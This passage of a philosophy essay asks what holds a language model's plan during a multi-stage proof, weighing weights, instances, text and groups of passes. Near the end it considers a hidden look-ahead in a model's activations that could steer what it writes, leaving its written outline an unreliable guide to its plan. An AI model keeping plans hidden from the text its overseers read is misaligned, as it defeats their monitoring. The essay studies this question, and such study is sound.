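A second model that takes over after the first stage receives the text but has to compute its own activations, because the first model's stored activations only work with the weights that produced them. Beckmann and Butlin apply this to the couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with "rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it might form a different plan and end the line with "habit". They conclude that a conversation with two models probably contains two minds, one after the other, and therefore prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread.

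The proof differs from the couplet because its outline is in the text. A competent second model would probably go on to the stage about products. It would lose only what the first model had prepared but not written, such as a particular trick for that stage. We can therefore reasonably say that the thread holds the written outline, but the virtual instance is a better candidate for holding the whole plan, including the unwritten part.

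An experimenter could estimate how large the hidden part of the plan is by having the same model continue some copies of the proof after the outline and a different model continue others. If the first model had a hidden plan, its continuations should agree more often on how to prove the second stage. Some of that agreement would come from general habits, so the experimenter would also need to know which method each model favours when it has not started the proof.

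Congdon extends the case to two models that alternate at every token. He expects that the text would still be coherent, but doubts that there would be any thread to identify. Yet if the models completed all three stages in order, we would need to explain how thousands of separate choices added up to one proof. The shared text would explain this, which is a reason to count the text as part of whatever holds the plan.

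Congdon and Birch also mention mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different sets of weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is not a change of model, because all tokens go through the same attention layers and every set of expert weights reads from and adds to the same lists of activations.

### Someone rewrites a line

Suppose an editor replaces the stage about products with a proof by induction. This is easy to do. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, explains in a post on chatbots that developers can insert lines labelled as the assistant's, and that a model processes supplied text in the same way as text it generated. The model could notice the change only by comparing the inserted line with what it would have predicted.

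If the model then proves the second stage by induction, its plan has changed although its weights have not, which is strong evidence that the weights do not hold the plan. The edit takes effect only when the program recomputes the stored activations from the changed line onwards. Later passes read those activations rather than the words themselves, so if the editor changed only the words, the model would continue with the old plan.

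The sequence now has a plan that it did not form. This does not rule out the sequence as the plan's holder, since people often adopt plans that others have made for them. But adopting a plan usually includes some readiness to reject it. An experimenter could test for this by inserting a method that cannot work and checking whether the model detects the failure and returns to a sound method. If it did, it would be treating the inserted line as a plan to assess. If it followed every inserted line to the end, the plan would belong more to the experimenter than to the sequence.

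### The server deletes the stored activations

Services often delete stored activations between a user's messages to free memory, and recompute them from the text when the next message arrives. Beckmann and Butlin say this is also standard practice when a conversation moves to another server. With the same weights and text, the recomputed activations match the originals except for small rounding differences. Recomputing recovers even an unwritten plan such as "rabbit", though the plan would probably be lost if the model changed.

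Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways to count the holders. Each server might host a new virtual instance that begins by reconstructing its predecessor's history, or there might be a single instance whose internal states stop and restart. The choice makes little difference to the proof, because the recomputed activations guide the same remaining steps either way.

A language model that loses its stored state can rebuild all of it from the text. Losing its stored plan harms the DRC much more, because the board shows where the boxes are but not where the network had planned to push them.

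This case also affects the dispute with Birch, who argues that a transcript is too thin a link between one step and the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention provides far richer links. In Llama 3 70B, the pass at position 101 draws on 64,000 links (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. The text and the weights together determine all these numbers, so they add no information that the transcript lacks. But the links do let earlier passes directly affect later ones while the model is writing, which a lasting plan requires.

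### One outline, two proofs

A program can also sample two continuations from the same outline. One might prove the second stage by counting and the other by algebra. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes sampling as committing to one branch of a tree of possible continuations. Here the program follows two branches, each with its own plan for the rest of the proof.

If the weights held both plans, they would hold incompatible plans for the same stage, as they would across thousands of other conversations. In a person, this would be a failure of planning, but here it causes no problem because neither proof affects the other. It is more natural to say the plans have two holders with a shared beginning. Chalmers's definition of a thread allows this, since one instance can have two successors.

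*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares branches of a model, which started from the same prompt and then sampled different reasoning. An observer could often predict one branch's answers from evidence about another, so the branches share many beliefs. Evidence from the same branch usually gave better predictions, sometimes much better. If plans work similarly, the weights supply general tendencies, such as a preference for algebra, and each branch adds a particular plan.

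Birch sees random sampling as another obstacle to a lasting holder, because the model's internal states at one step leave much about its next states undetermined. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers with the example of a person who lists five activities, gives each a probability and lets a random device choose. If the device picks a walk, the person who goes for the walk is still the person who made the list. The same holds along each branch of the proof, because the outline still guides it whichever tokens the program samples. But a person could refuse to go for the walk, whereas the model has to continue from whatever token the program picks, though the model can later write that the step was a mistake.

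### A notebook without an owner

These cases suggest that the text is part of what holds the plan. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) offers a way to understand this through the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and records useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up its address on 53rd Street and walks there. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

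Clark and Chalmers do not count every written record as part of a mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, although Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. A model's own text is at least as constantly available and easy to consult as the notebook, and the model often relies on it without checking. The edited line fails the last condition because no earlier pass endorsed it. If someone changed Otto's entry to 54th Street, we would be just as unsure whether he believed it.

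Gertler, a critic, separates the claim that a tool such as a calculator can take part in a person's thinking from the more contentious claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Other critics object that ink on paper has meaning only because people give it meaning, or that control over what Otto does remains in his head.

The objection about control points to a difference between Otto and the proof. Otto would still be a person with wishes and habits if he lost his notebook, but removing the proof's text would leave no comparable owner of the plan, because the weights contain no plan for this proof and each pass has already ended. The extended mind argument can make a text part of an existing agent, but it doesn't show that there is an agent. In the proof, the text is more like the sequence's own memory than a tool it uses.

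The comparison fits better when a program clears the model's context during a long task and keeps the plan in a separate file. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to frame an AI self, including as the whole "scaffolded" system around the model. If each new run reads the file, continues the work and updates the plan, this larger system is the best candidate for what holds the plan.

### Could the passes form a group?

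Rethink Priorities compares a chatbot service to an agency of identical writers who take turns extending a script. Perhaps such an agency can have a plan that no writer has. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarises his book with Philip Pettit. They argue that social scientists often need to attribute beliefs and goals to groups as well as to their members, but that group agency still has its foundations in individuals.

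The discursive dilemma is a standard example of how a group's view can differ from that of most of its members. Three judges must decide whether a defendant made a contract and whether the defendant broke it. The defendant is liable only if both are true.

| | Contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

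The court cannot adopt all three majority views without contradicting itself. If it accepts the first two and reasons from them, it finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree.

The full Leela engine's search program combines the results of many passes by a fixed rule, much as the court combines votes. With enough search, the engine finds the right move in nearly all the forgotten puzzles, which the first pass alone gets wrong. The engine's search tree holds the line of play that supports that move.

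Members of a group normally have their own goals before they join and often know only part of what the group is doing, whereas a pass in a proof does not exist until the sequence reaches it and has access to the whole outline. More importantly, List and Pettit build group agents out of individual agents, and there is little reason to think that a single pass is an agent. If it isn't, the sequence is no more a group than a person is a group of brain cells, but the sequence can still hold the plan.

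In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts group agency with Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals synchronise their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist. Someone who doubts that groups exist could explain a committee's plan through its members' intentions towards one another. It would be harder to explain the proof this way, because nobody has shown that a pass has intentions towards other passes.

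### What planning inside each pass changes

The argument so far would work even if each pass only read the outline and chose the next token. If passes also look ahead, as Haiku did when it prepared for "rabbit", they might be small planners that cooperate, or parts whose look-ahead serves one longer plan.

Haiku's hidden plan lasts beyond the pass that formed it because later passes receive it through attention, whereas a later Leela pass has to find the rook move again. Beckmann and Butlin call Haiku's plan intention-like because it forms before the action, guides the action and brings about the result it represents.

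Cooperation normally requires partners with aims of their own, and training gives passes little opportunity to develop them. Ordinary training adjusts a pass partly for how it helps later predictions, and reinforcement learning usually rewards it for contributing to a correct result. Both make a pass look more like part of a larger system than a cooperating agent. The passes in Wu and colleagues' myopic models would be closer to separate agents whose computations help later passes only incidentally. Pre-caching matters little in small models, so the evidence that passes do work for later ones is stronger for larger models.

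An experiment could test whether hidden look-ahead serves the written plan. When the outline lists products as the next stage, an experimenter could edit the model's activations so that it prepares for induction instead. If later passes restored the preparation for products, the hidden look-ahead would be subordinate to the outline, much as the DRC can recompute the player's path from its plan for the boxes. If the model switched to induction and then wrote a reason for changing course, the hidden plan would be controlling what the model wrote. The sequence would still be the best candidate for the plan's holder, because its stored activations carry the hidden plan between passes, but the outline would no longer be a reliable guide to that plan.
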